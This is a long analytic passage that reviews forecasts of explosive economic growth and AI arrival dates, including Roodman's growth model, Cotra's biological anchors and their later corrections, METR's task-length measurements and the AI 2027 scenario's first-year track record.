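The economist Robin Hanson interpreted the same history as a series of jumps in the growth rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted three periods of exponential growth, which he called modes, to estimates of world output over two million years. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry.

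The economy thus grew about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. If another mode sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson said that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a mode within the next century.

"Weakly" is the right word, since three modes supply only two ratios. The industrial figure is also doubtful. A doubling every 6.3 years means growth of more than 11% a year, which the world economy has never achieved. In Hanson's fit, present growth is a mixture of the farming and industrial modes and is still accelerating, but world growth was slower after 1973 than in the two decades before. Hanson may therefore have extrapolated a postwar boom, much as Engels extrapolated forty years of stagnant wages.

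### Roodman's random curve

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, made the most careful attempt to turn the long-run record into a forecast. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Earlier researchers had mostly drawn a smooth curve through the data and measured the distance of each point from it. But a plague or a run of good harvests changes where all later growth starts from, much as a silicon shortage does in Farmer and Lafond's model of solar prices. Roodman's model therefore adds a random shock at every instant. In rough form,

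growth rate = s·y^b + δ + ε,

where y is gross world product (the world's total output), s is a constant, δ covers steady influences such as depreciation, and ε is the shock. The model yields a probability distribution for output at each later date instead of a single path.

Roodman found b to be 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, using estimates of output since 10,000 BC. Most observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the fitted model's distributions for them. The fit is so close that even the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from one curve. Starting from output in 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for output becoming infinite and a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹ that this never happens.

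That last number is the chance of escaping an explosion if the model is right. The chance that the model is wrong is dozens of orders of magnitude greater. Roodman rejected the literal result as incompatible with physics. He pointed out that explosion can turn into implosion when growth in a model uses up natural resources, and he took the exercise as evidence that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

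The date depends heavily on the fitted curve. If shocks are left out, the formula 1/(b·g₀) gives a singularity 28 years after 2019 only if growth in 2019 was about 6.5%. Growth was actually about 3%, which with the same b puts the singularity 61 years away, around 2080. The forecast therefore assumes that the economy will soon return to a curve it has already left, as population had left von Foerster's by 1980. With Roodman's b and s unchanged, each further year of 3% growth delays the expected date by about half a year.

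### How AI could restore the loop

The strongest reason to expect another acceleration is the mechanism behind growth, and it barely depends on the ancient data. A society can accumulate machines by investing part of its output, but it cannot accumulate workers that way, because richer people no longer have more children. If AI systems and robots could do all the work people do, investment would produce workers too. Alexander makes this point about research, where AI might turn money into researchers.

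The argument takes only a little algebra. Let K be everything that investment can multiply, and let γ be the share of income that goes to inputs it cannot multiply. Output is then A·K^(1−γ). Suppose that doubling K eventually raises technology, A, by a factor of 2^r, because part of K does research. If people invest a constant share of output, K grows according to

dK/dt ∝ K^(1−γ+r),

which is the singularity equation with b = r − γ.

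As an illustration, suppose r is 0.3. If labour receives 60% of income and land 10%, then γ is 0.7 and b is −0.4, so growth fades unless the number of workers rises. If AI replaces labour, only land remains fixed, so γ falls to 0.1 and b rises to 0.2. Growth then accelerates, even though each new idea is harder to find than the last. The acceleration need not be sudden, since with growth starting at 10% a year, the singularity is still fifty years away.

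Davidson examined this argument in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* He defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. He found that many standard growth models produce it if AI can replace human workers in nearly all tasks, and he gave it a probability of more than 10% by 2100. He also thought it plausible that growth would stay near its present rate or fade as population stopped growing.

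Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reached a similar view in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They considered nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation and shortages of physical inputs, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They still concluded that high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted.

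In 2025 Epoch AI released GATE, a model that links growth to spending on AI. In the model, investment in chips and research increases the computing power available for AI. More computing power automates more tasks, which raises output and allows more investment. In the default run, the best amount for society to invest in AI in 2025 was about $25 trillion, dozens of times what companies spent. Investors may have been far too cautious, or they may have doubted that more computing power leads so reliably to more automation. GATE assumes that link, so its results cannot show which explanation is right.

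### The data before 1500

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, criticised the historical argument in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). One of his objections is that nobody knows the ancient world's population at all precisely, let alone its output.

The datasets are also less independent than they look. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (What We Owe the Future, 2023) explains that the economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on a single 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for his estimates before 1500. Kremer used the same atlas. DeLong's *Estimating World GDP* (1998) took its population figures from Kremer and had to reconstruct incomes before 1820, in one version by inferring them from population growth. A close fit to such a series partly reflects the assumptions used to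 build it. DeLong himself warns, in a text hosted by Equitable Growth, that estimates can agree without being correct.

Growth has certainly become faster, however bad the data are. Estimates of world population in 10,000 BC range from about one million to fifteen million. Growing from anywhere in that range to 425 million by 1500 requires an average rate of between 0.03% and 0.05% a year, compared with about 2% in the 1960s. No plausible correction to the data would close that gap. But an average over eleven thousand years cannot show whether the growth rate rose smoothly or in jumps, and the singularity forecasts depend on a smooth rise.

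### One curve or one revolution

Garfinkel's other main objection is that the industrial revolution may have been a one-off change, not the steep part of an old curve. On this reading, growth was slow and had no strong upward trend for thousands of years. Then a particular combination of causes, perhaps including science, coal and new institutions, raised it to a new level within a few centuries. A hyperbola would fit both periods fairly well even though no single process produced them.

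Kremer's figures give this reading some support. Between 1000 BC and 1500 the population rose 8.5-fold, and his simple model predicts that its growth rate should have risen by the same factor, but the rate less than doubled. Most of the evidence for smooth acceleration comes from the centuries after 1500, when a one-off revolution would also have appeared. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, likewise treats the revolution as a threshold, which he dates to about 1700, though he thinks a growth spiral began after humanity crossed it.

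Defenders of the curve can answer that Kremer's mechanism explains both revolutions with one cause, while Garfinkel's reading needs a separate explanation for each. They can add that wars and epidemics disturbed growth for centuries at a time, which a model with random shocks allows for. This reply is fair, but it shows only that the data are consistent with a single curve, and they are also consistent with a few separate jumps. Garfinkel's reading leaves room for a third jump caused by AI, but the case for one has to come from evidence about AI.

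### Tasks that resist automation

The bottleneck objection applies even to forecasts that don't rely on ancient history. If an economy needs many tasks done and machines become superb at most of them, the remaining tasks limit how fast the economy can grow. A factory that can design a product in a second still has to wait for parts, safety trials or official approval.

How much this matters depends on how easily people can replace one task's output with another's. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero if the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions. Suppose machines do all but a fraction f of tasks at no cost, and every worker moves to what remains. If σ is below 1, output can rise at most by a factor of

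(1/f)^(1/(1−σ)).

| Share of tasks automated | Maximum rise in output, σ = 0 | Maximum rise in output, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |

As long as people must do any essential task, then, there is no singularity. However, the limits in the table still allow very fast growth on the way to them. A tenfold rise in output over twenty years would mean growth of 12% a year, and a hundredfold rise would mean 26%. The speed of automation therefore matters as much as its eventual extent.

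The historical evidence supports the sceptics. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today, but growth in income per head hardly changed. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti used the record of past automation to calibrate a model in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. Growth in the model accelerates slowly, because it is limited by the tasks that people still do, whose productivity improves slowly. Output is 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration.

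Someone who expects explosive growth can reply that earlier machines replaced particular skills, whereas an AI system able to learn any job could take over the work at each new bottleneck as it appeared. If that happens within a decade or two, a model calibrated to the twentieth century will greatly underestimate the effect. This is a good objection to relying on past averages, but it assumes that AI will be able to learn any job, which is the point in dispute, and robots would need that ability as much as software. Physical limits would also remain, since drug trials have to wait for patients to recover or fall ill, and mines and power stations take years to build. Erdil and Besiroglu regarded such limits as one of the main open questions. Governments might also slow automation deliberately, in which case forecasts of explosive growth would have helped to prevent that growth.

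### What the long-run data can support

The long-run record counts against the common assumption that growth of 2 or 3% a year is permanent. Growth that fast began only a couple of centuries ago, and nobody living before then had experienced anything like it. Roodman writes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that "the range of possible futures is wide."

The same record gives wildly different probabilities under different readings. Someone who sees two unrelated revolutions in about 12,000 years, and takes them as a base rate, would expect one every 6,000 years and give a third about a 1.2% chance of starting by 2100. Someone who accepts Roodman's curve would put an explosion by then close to certain. A forecaster who gives the curve a 20% chance of being right and the base rate 80% arrives at

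0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.012 ≈ 21%.

Nearly all of that comes from the 20%, and we can't estimate that figure from the ancient data, because both readings fit them. The modern data are a reason to lower it, because world growth has been below Roodman's curve for decades. Evidence that AI is starting to replace workers and researchers across the economy could justify raising it, but that evidence would have to come from studying AI itself.

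## Forecasting AI from computing power

AI researchers were predicting dates for human-level machines long before anyone could measure AI's effect on the economy. Most early predictions rested on the researchers' sense of how fast their field was moving. Later forecasters tried to calculate the date by estimating how much computing power such a machine would need and when someone would be able to afford it.

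### Early predictions

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in 1994, give or take ten years.

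Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the original texts for Open Philanthropy and concluded that the early researchers had been too optimistic, but less so than people often claim. In the passage containing Simon's sentence, he also expected people to keep many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, while 42% thought they were more than fifty years away.

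Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 257 predictions made since the 1950s, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The experts contradicted one another, and their dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

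The record of past AI predictions gives no reason to trust a date just because an AI researcher proposed it. However, the record does not prove any particular forecast wrong, and the predictions are not independent of one another. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one such collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, or one man's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

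### Moravec's comparison with the brain

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computation it would take to do the work of the retina, the best-understood part of the brain, and scaled the result up to the whole brain. He arrived at about 10¹³ operations a second. Based on the trend in computer speeds, he expected both supercomputers with that capacity and human-level AI by about 2010.

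If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a tenfold error in the estimate for the brain moves the forecast date by only five years. Supercomputers did reach 10¹³ operations a second before 2010, but human-level AI did not follow. Moravec had assumed that once the hardware was fast enough, somebody would soon work out how to program it. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), in 1999 he moved his date to 2040, and in about 2000 Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, used similar reasoning to predict AI in the late 2020s.

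### Cotra's biological anchors

Modern AI systems learn from data, and training one takes far more computation than running it for a second. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, therefore focused on the cost of training. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) estimates when a developer could afford to train a model that, run in many copies, would amount to transformative AI. She estimated separately how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods and when somebody could pay for that much.

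Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra used the human brain as evidence of what it might take. Epoch AI summarises the six "biological anchors" she considered:

- The lifetime anchor counts all the computation that one brain performs between birth and the age of 32.
- The evolution anchor counts all the computation that animals have performed since the first neurons. Cotra assumed about 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm on average.
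- The genome anchor assumes a model that computes as much per second as a brain but has only as many adjustable numbers, or parameters, as the human genome has bytes.
- Three neural-network anchors assume a model that computes as much as a brain and has as many parameters as is usual for a network of that size. They differ in the "effective horizon", which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better. It is at most about 17 minutes for the short horizon, 12 days for the medium one and 32 years for the long one.

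For the genome and neural-network anchors, the computation needed is roughly

operations per second of experience × seconds of experience per data point × number of data points.

Training a model to predict the next word provides immediate feedback, while each piece of feedback on running a company might take months. Cotra considered the length of this delay, called the horizon, the largest source of uncertainty. She divided 90% of the probability among six anchors, or estimates of the computation needed for training, and assigned the other 10% to the possibility that all six were far too low.

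Cotra extended three trends to estimate when a developer could pay for the necessary computation. The price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, until it had fallen about a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Her model put the probability of transformative AI at about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

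### Which input moves the date most

A simplified version needs only three numbers. Let C be the computation used in the largest training run of 2020, R the computation needed for transformative AI with 2020 methods, and g the yearly growth in effective computation, which counts a doubling in algorithmic efficiency the same as a doubling in computation. The number of years needed is

t = log(R/C) / log(g).

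C was about 10²³ operations, the figure for the language model GPT-3. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander reports that Cotra expected g to be about 3.6, but it was 10.7 according to Epoch AI's data. The table treats each anchor as a single number.

| Anchor | Operations needed | Cotra's weight | Year reached if g = 3.6 | Year reached if g = 10.7 |
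|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10³² | 15% | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |

These dates are earlier than Cotra's partly because she expected growth to slow. Her doubling times after 2025 combine to give only about 2.5-fold growth a year, and spending would eventually reach its ceiling.

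The choice of anchor has the largest effect on the date if the extreme anchors are taken seriously, since the lifetime and evolution anchors are 23 years apart at the slower growth rate. But the four anchors between them, which had 75% of the weight, span only nine years, and correcting the growth rate moves the medium-horizon date by about the same amount. Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important, because a tenfold error in R shifts the date by 1.8 years at the slower rate and by one year at the faster rate.

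Cotra spread her estimate of R over many orders of magnitude but used a single value for each growth rate. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that this made the model overconfident. In the table, only the lifetime anchor falls before 2033 at the slower growth rate, which gives a probability of 5%. At the faster rate, four anchors do, with a combined weight of 60%. Giving the faster rate a 20% chance would have raised the probability to 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%, about three times as high.

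### Cotra's revisions

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of 2040. Two years earlier, she had put the chance by 2036 at 15%.

Her main reason was that she now thought a less capable system would be enough. She had pictured one able to do almost any job that a person can do remotely, including scientific research. Now she thought it would only need to automate most AI research, because the faster research would soon produce systems that could do the rest. Programming also gives quick feedback and leaves plenty of written examples to learn from, which made a short horizon more plausible. The shift from 2050 to 2040 therefore came only partly from new evidence about the pace of progress.

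Cotra also found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of almost ten. By the formula above, correcting this makes the forecast nearly two years earlier. A smaller correction makes it later. She had assumed that a model with N parameters needs data in proportion to N^0.8, but in 2022 researchers found that the most efficient amount grows in proportion to N. A model a thousand times larger than an existing one would therefore need a thousand times as much data, rather than about 250 times as much, so training it would take four times as much computation as she had assumed.

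Cotra also expected rising investment to speed up research. But as a commenter on Astral Codex Ten noted, none of her changes simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress, and underestimating that rate turned out to be her largest error. She has since given a median of 2031 or 2032, and a 25% chance by 2028, for a milestone well short of transformative AI. In 2026 she also forecast the length of tasks that AI systems could finish.

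### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in an imaginary dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), that the biological anchors are no evidence of when AGI will arrive. He thinks the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires given that knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first, and not knowing either of the other two is enough to ruin the forecast.

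Yudkowsky's best-known argument is an analogy between energy and computation. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive once we can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy so differently that the comparison is useless for forecasting, and he thinks they use computation just as differently.

The analogy is a good argument against using the brain to find the threshold. It is a weaker argument against using computation to measure AI progress, because developers have repeatedly improved AI systems by training them with more computation.

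Yudkowsky also argued that estimates like Cotra's are predictably too high, because researchers look for the most efficient way to get a result and in thirty years would find methods that nobody knew in 2020. Cotra had included algorithmic progress, but Yudkowsky doubted that a steady halving of the computation required could represent it. If it could, someone with the techniques of 2006 and about fifty times as much computing power should have been able to match any AI system of 2021. He thought this was plainly false, since researchers in 2006 were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers. This is a serious problem for the method, because a new technique can make possible what no affordable amount of computation could do before, and a smooth efficiency curve does not capture such jumps.

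He added that Cotra's median forecast was thirty years away, which is proverbially how far away AI is predicted to be. Vinge's main prediction in 1993 was also for thirty years. Cotra's defenders replied that past forecasts fit this pattern only loosely. They also argued that if AI arrives in the next decade or two, "a few decades" will have been a good answer for a long time.

The main defence of the model is that it gives something like an upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive. It estimates when one expensive route becomes affordable, and AI will arrive sooner if somebody finds a cheaper one. Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, made this argument in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Yudkowsky answered that the bound holds only if the expensive route works, and he suspected that models like GPT-3 would not improve far beyond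 its level. Models have improved greatly since then, though developers have also added new kinds of training.

The defence treats Cotra's result as an upper bound, which is not a median, but she used it as a rough central estimate. She reasoned that obstacles missing from the model, such as regulation or a shortage of data, might offset the routes that need less computing power. Nothing in her calculation supports that judgement. Yudkowsky has been right so far about the direction of the error, although AI has yet to meet Cotra's definition. Alexander credits him with seeing that AI would come before 2050 if deep learning paid off early or if researchers found something better in the meantime.

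### The inputs against later measurements

John Crox compared the assumptions of Cotra's model and Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of it with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Alexander used Crox's figures in the retrospective. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. She left out the growing length of training runs. Her largest error was in algorithmic efficiency. She expected it to rise by about 30% a year, but it rose by about 200% a year.

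The next table corrects one input at a time and shows how long it then takes to reach the medium-horizon anchor. Each growth figure is a yearly multiple.

| Computation used in training | Algorithmic efficiency | Combined | Years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 (Cotra) | 1.3 (Cotra) | 3.6 | 20.6 |
| 3.6 (measured) | 1.3 (Cotra) | 4.7 | 17.1 |
| 2.8 (Cotra) | 3.0 (measured) | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| 3.6 (measured) | 3.0 (measured) | 10.7 | 11.1 |

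Correcting algorithmic efficiency alone removes about eight of the nine and a half years.

Cotra had warned about this input, writing "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". She relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every sixteen months. She assumed a slower rate because many researchers had been working directly on such narrow benchmarks, while nobody could work directly on a transformative model. Even without this adjustment, efficiency would have grown by only about 70% a year. Most of the error came from using AlexNet as the guide. AlexNet was an easy target by then, with the simple improvements already made, and later research found much faster progress on harder tasks.

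The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed the problem at the time. Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model was mostly an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue, and mentioned in passing that her forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image classifiers. Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that the result depended on one or two weakly supported numbers.

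The supply of computing power was still growing quickly in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google-designed AI chips, doubled between the second and third quarters. Such figures include chips for every purpose, so they do not show how much computation went into any single training run.

### The link between computation and capability

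When Crox put Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's model, the predicted date for full automation of the economy moved from 2040 to late 2034. It moved to about 2030 only when he also added his own estimate of how much AI research 2024 systems could already automate. Alexander attributes the 2030 date to Epoch AI's numbers alone. He finds it encouraging that correcting one or two inputs gives roughly the date many forecasters now expect. On this view, Cotra's method was sound even though her inputs were wrong.

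The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Several years of the shift came from Crox's estimate of what AI could already do, which he admitted was hard to base on data. Many of today's forecasters have also read these models or built their own versions, so their opinions are not an independent check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasts based on computing power now centre on the 2030s, but that the field has no resolved forecasts of human-level AI with which to test its methods. Researchers can compare Cotra's growth rates with five years of data, but they cannot yet check whether 3 × 10³⁴ operations, or any other number in her table, is enough.

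There is some indirect evidence about the link. AI systems have kept improving as developers trained them with more effective computation, which supports the assumption that computation matters. If effective computation grew at the measured rate, it passed the lifetime anchor in about 2025, but transformative AI has not arrived. This is evidence against the lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave the least weight, but it is only weak evidence about the other anchors, which are at least thousands of times higher.

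In 2024 developers found that models solve harder problems if they compute for longer before answering. Cotra's model counts only the computation used in training. Alexander considers the omission minor next to the roughly twelve orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and the middle anchors. Some of his critics reply that the 2024 discovery was the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Alexander is probably right about a forecast spanning thirty years, but the omission matters more to someone choosing between 2029 and 2033 as a forecast date.

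Algorithmic progress also makes it harder to separate the inputs from the link. If efficiency improves ten times faster on some tasks than on others, a model has no single amount of effective computation. The threefold yearly gain was measured on tasks that AI developers already know how to train for, but Cotra needed the rate for a transformative task, which no one has measured.

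## The task-length trend and the AI 2027 forecasts

Since 2025 many forecasters have extrapolated a measure of AI ability, the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish, so that they don't have to rely on the uncertain link between computing power and ability. The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems. Some forecasters have used the trend to predict that AI will take over AI research within a few years and transform society soon afterwards.

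### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with a given success rate. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR assembles more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a computer can check the result.
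2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.

The curve is logistic, and one can write it as

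p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. METR gave GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These figures make k about 0.8, so the curve predicts 98% success on one-minute tasks and 26% on eight-hour tasks.

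On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, never succeeded at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance at every two-hour task. The people METR pays to do the tasks start without knowing the project, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would usually be faster, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to less than two hours of that person's work.

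### A shorter doubling time

In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the best models almost always completed tasks that take people under four minutes and rarely completed those that take over four hours. The 50% horizon, the task length at which models succeed half the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR found that an exponential curve fitted this trend much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, the shape behind the singularity forecasts.

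Later estimates of the pace were higher. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), calculated separate doubling times for 2024 and 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) added longer tasks and still found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, although the trend since 2024 was clearly faster. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

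| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to March 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Rate reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. He found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as thirty-minute ones. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so their progress in those years probably looked faster than it was. But their horizons have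 kept doubling at least as quickly on the harder part of the scale, which suggests that the later acceleration is real.

For its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR also tested models on less clear-cut work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of the tests. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest when a computer can recognise success. The 3.6-month doubling therefore describes progress on tasks with checkable answers, and a forecaster needs separate evidence to apply it to choosing a research direction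 or running a company.

### Robust growth and uncertain levels

METR treats each human completion time as exact, though it may come from a few people or from a guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, Ofir Reich (writing as ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with these uncertainties included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less certain. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who tried and failed, whom METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

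The growth rate is more robust because an error that affects all the human times equally cancels out. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles, and the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same. The growth rate would change only if the error depended on the length of the task. Reich identifies one possible error of this kind, which he could not test for. If METR gave its longest tasks to its most skilled people, an ordinary professional would need longer for them than METR's figures imply, and horizons would have grown faster than they seem to have.

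Measurements of the newest models are much noisier. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks, which left few to show the limit of its ability. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. The estimate of about a week comes from a newer set of tasks.

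### Cotra's forecast for 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological-anchors model and now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. The best measured model could then do tasks of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat under 20 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She raised her median to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours.

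By March she considered this much too low. Of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if it could be measured. If her January distribution was roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, it implied about a 1% chance of that outcome.

A working week is about 40 hours, which is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below her March guess. GPT-6 Astra was already available in September, and the year has a few weeks left. If the horizon doubles once more between September and December, it will end the year at about 80 hours, closer to her March guess than to her January median. Her January forecast was therefore too low and too narrow, though much closer than forecasters usually get by assuming that progress is about to stop.

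### One year ahead and five

Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a rough idea of how far this trend can be extended. The variance of a forecast τ years ahead is σ²(τ + τ²/m), where σ is the typical yearly shock and m is the number of past yearly changes the forecast is based on. The horizon doubled about 2.0 times in 2024, 2.7 times a year in early 2025 and 3.3 times a year at the latest rate. The standard deviation of these figures, about 0.7, can serve as σ.

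The table starts from 40 hours, with 2,000 hours to a work-year. The ranges should contain the outcome about two-thirds of the time if the model is right.

| Data used | One year ahead | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019: m = 7, 2.1 doublings a year | 170 hours (100 to 290) | 29 work-years (7 to 120) |
| Since 2024: m = 3, 2.7 doublings a year | 260 hours (150 to 460) | 230 work-years (40 to 1,400) |

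One year ahead, the typical error is a factor of less than two, smaller than the possible 2.3-fold error Reich found in today's level. Five years ahead, the two central forecasts differ eightfold, and the ranges are very wide but probably still too narrow. If yearly shocks are as correlated as they were for technology costs, the last range widens to about 20 to 2,800 work-years. The formula also assumes a constant average growth rate, but the three growth figures have risen each time.

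It is also unclear what a horizon of 230 work-years would mean. METR (2026) cautions that its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes months requires people to collaborate. Cotra points out that people usually divide a year-long software project into smaller pieces, so few tasks are a year long in the way that fixing a certain bug is an hour long. If every long project divides cleanly, agents that reliably finish two-week tasks could already carry out projects of any size. She doubts that projects divide quite so cleanly, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months. Even so, beyond some length, further doublings of the horizon may be a poor guide to what AI can do.

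### AI 2027 and its first year

The best-known forecast to use METR's trend is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over programming early in 2027 and AI research later that year, and superintelligence follows within months. The group presented this as a plausible course of events, and not all of them expected things to move so fast. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2028, and some of the others had later dates.

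The scenario's website suggested that if the task-length trend kept speeding up, then by March 2027 AI could complete software tasks that take people years, with 80% reliability. In one version of the underlying model, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into ten times the length of the first, as in the singularity equations. This assumption made the forecast date much earlier, but METR's data at the time favoured a plain exponential.

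Progress in 2025 was slower than in the scenario. In comments on tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, readers of the forum LessWrong noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while the accelerating curve required four hours by the end of the year. In the scenario, AI solved 85% of a standard set of programming problems by the end of August 2025, but the best actual score was about 75%. Early in 2026, the AI 2027 team judged that progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

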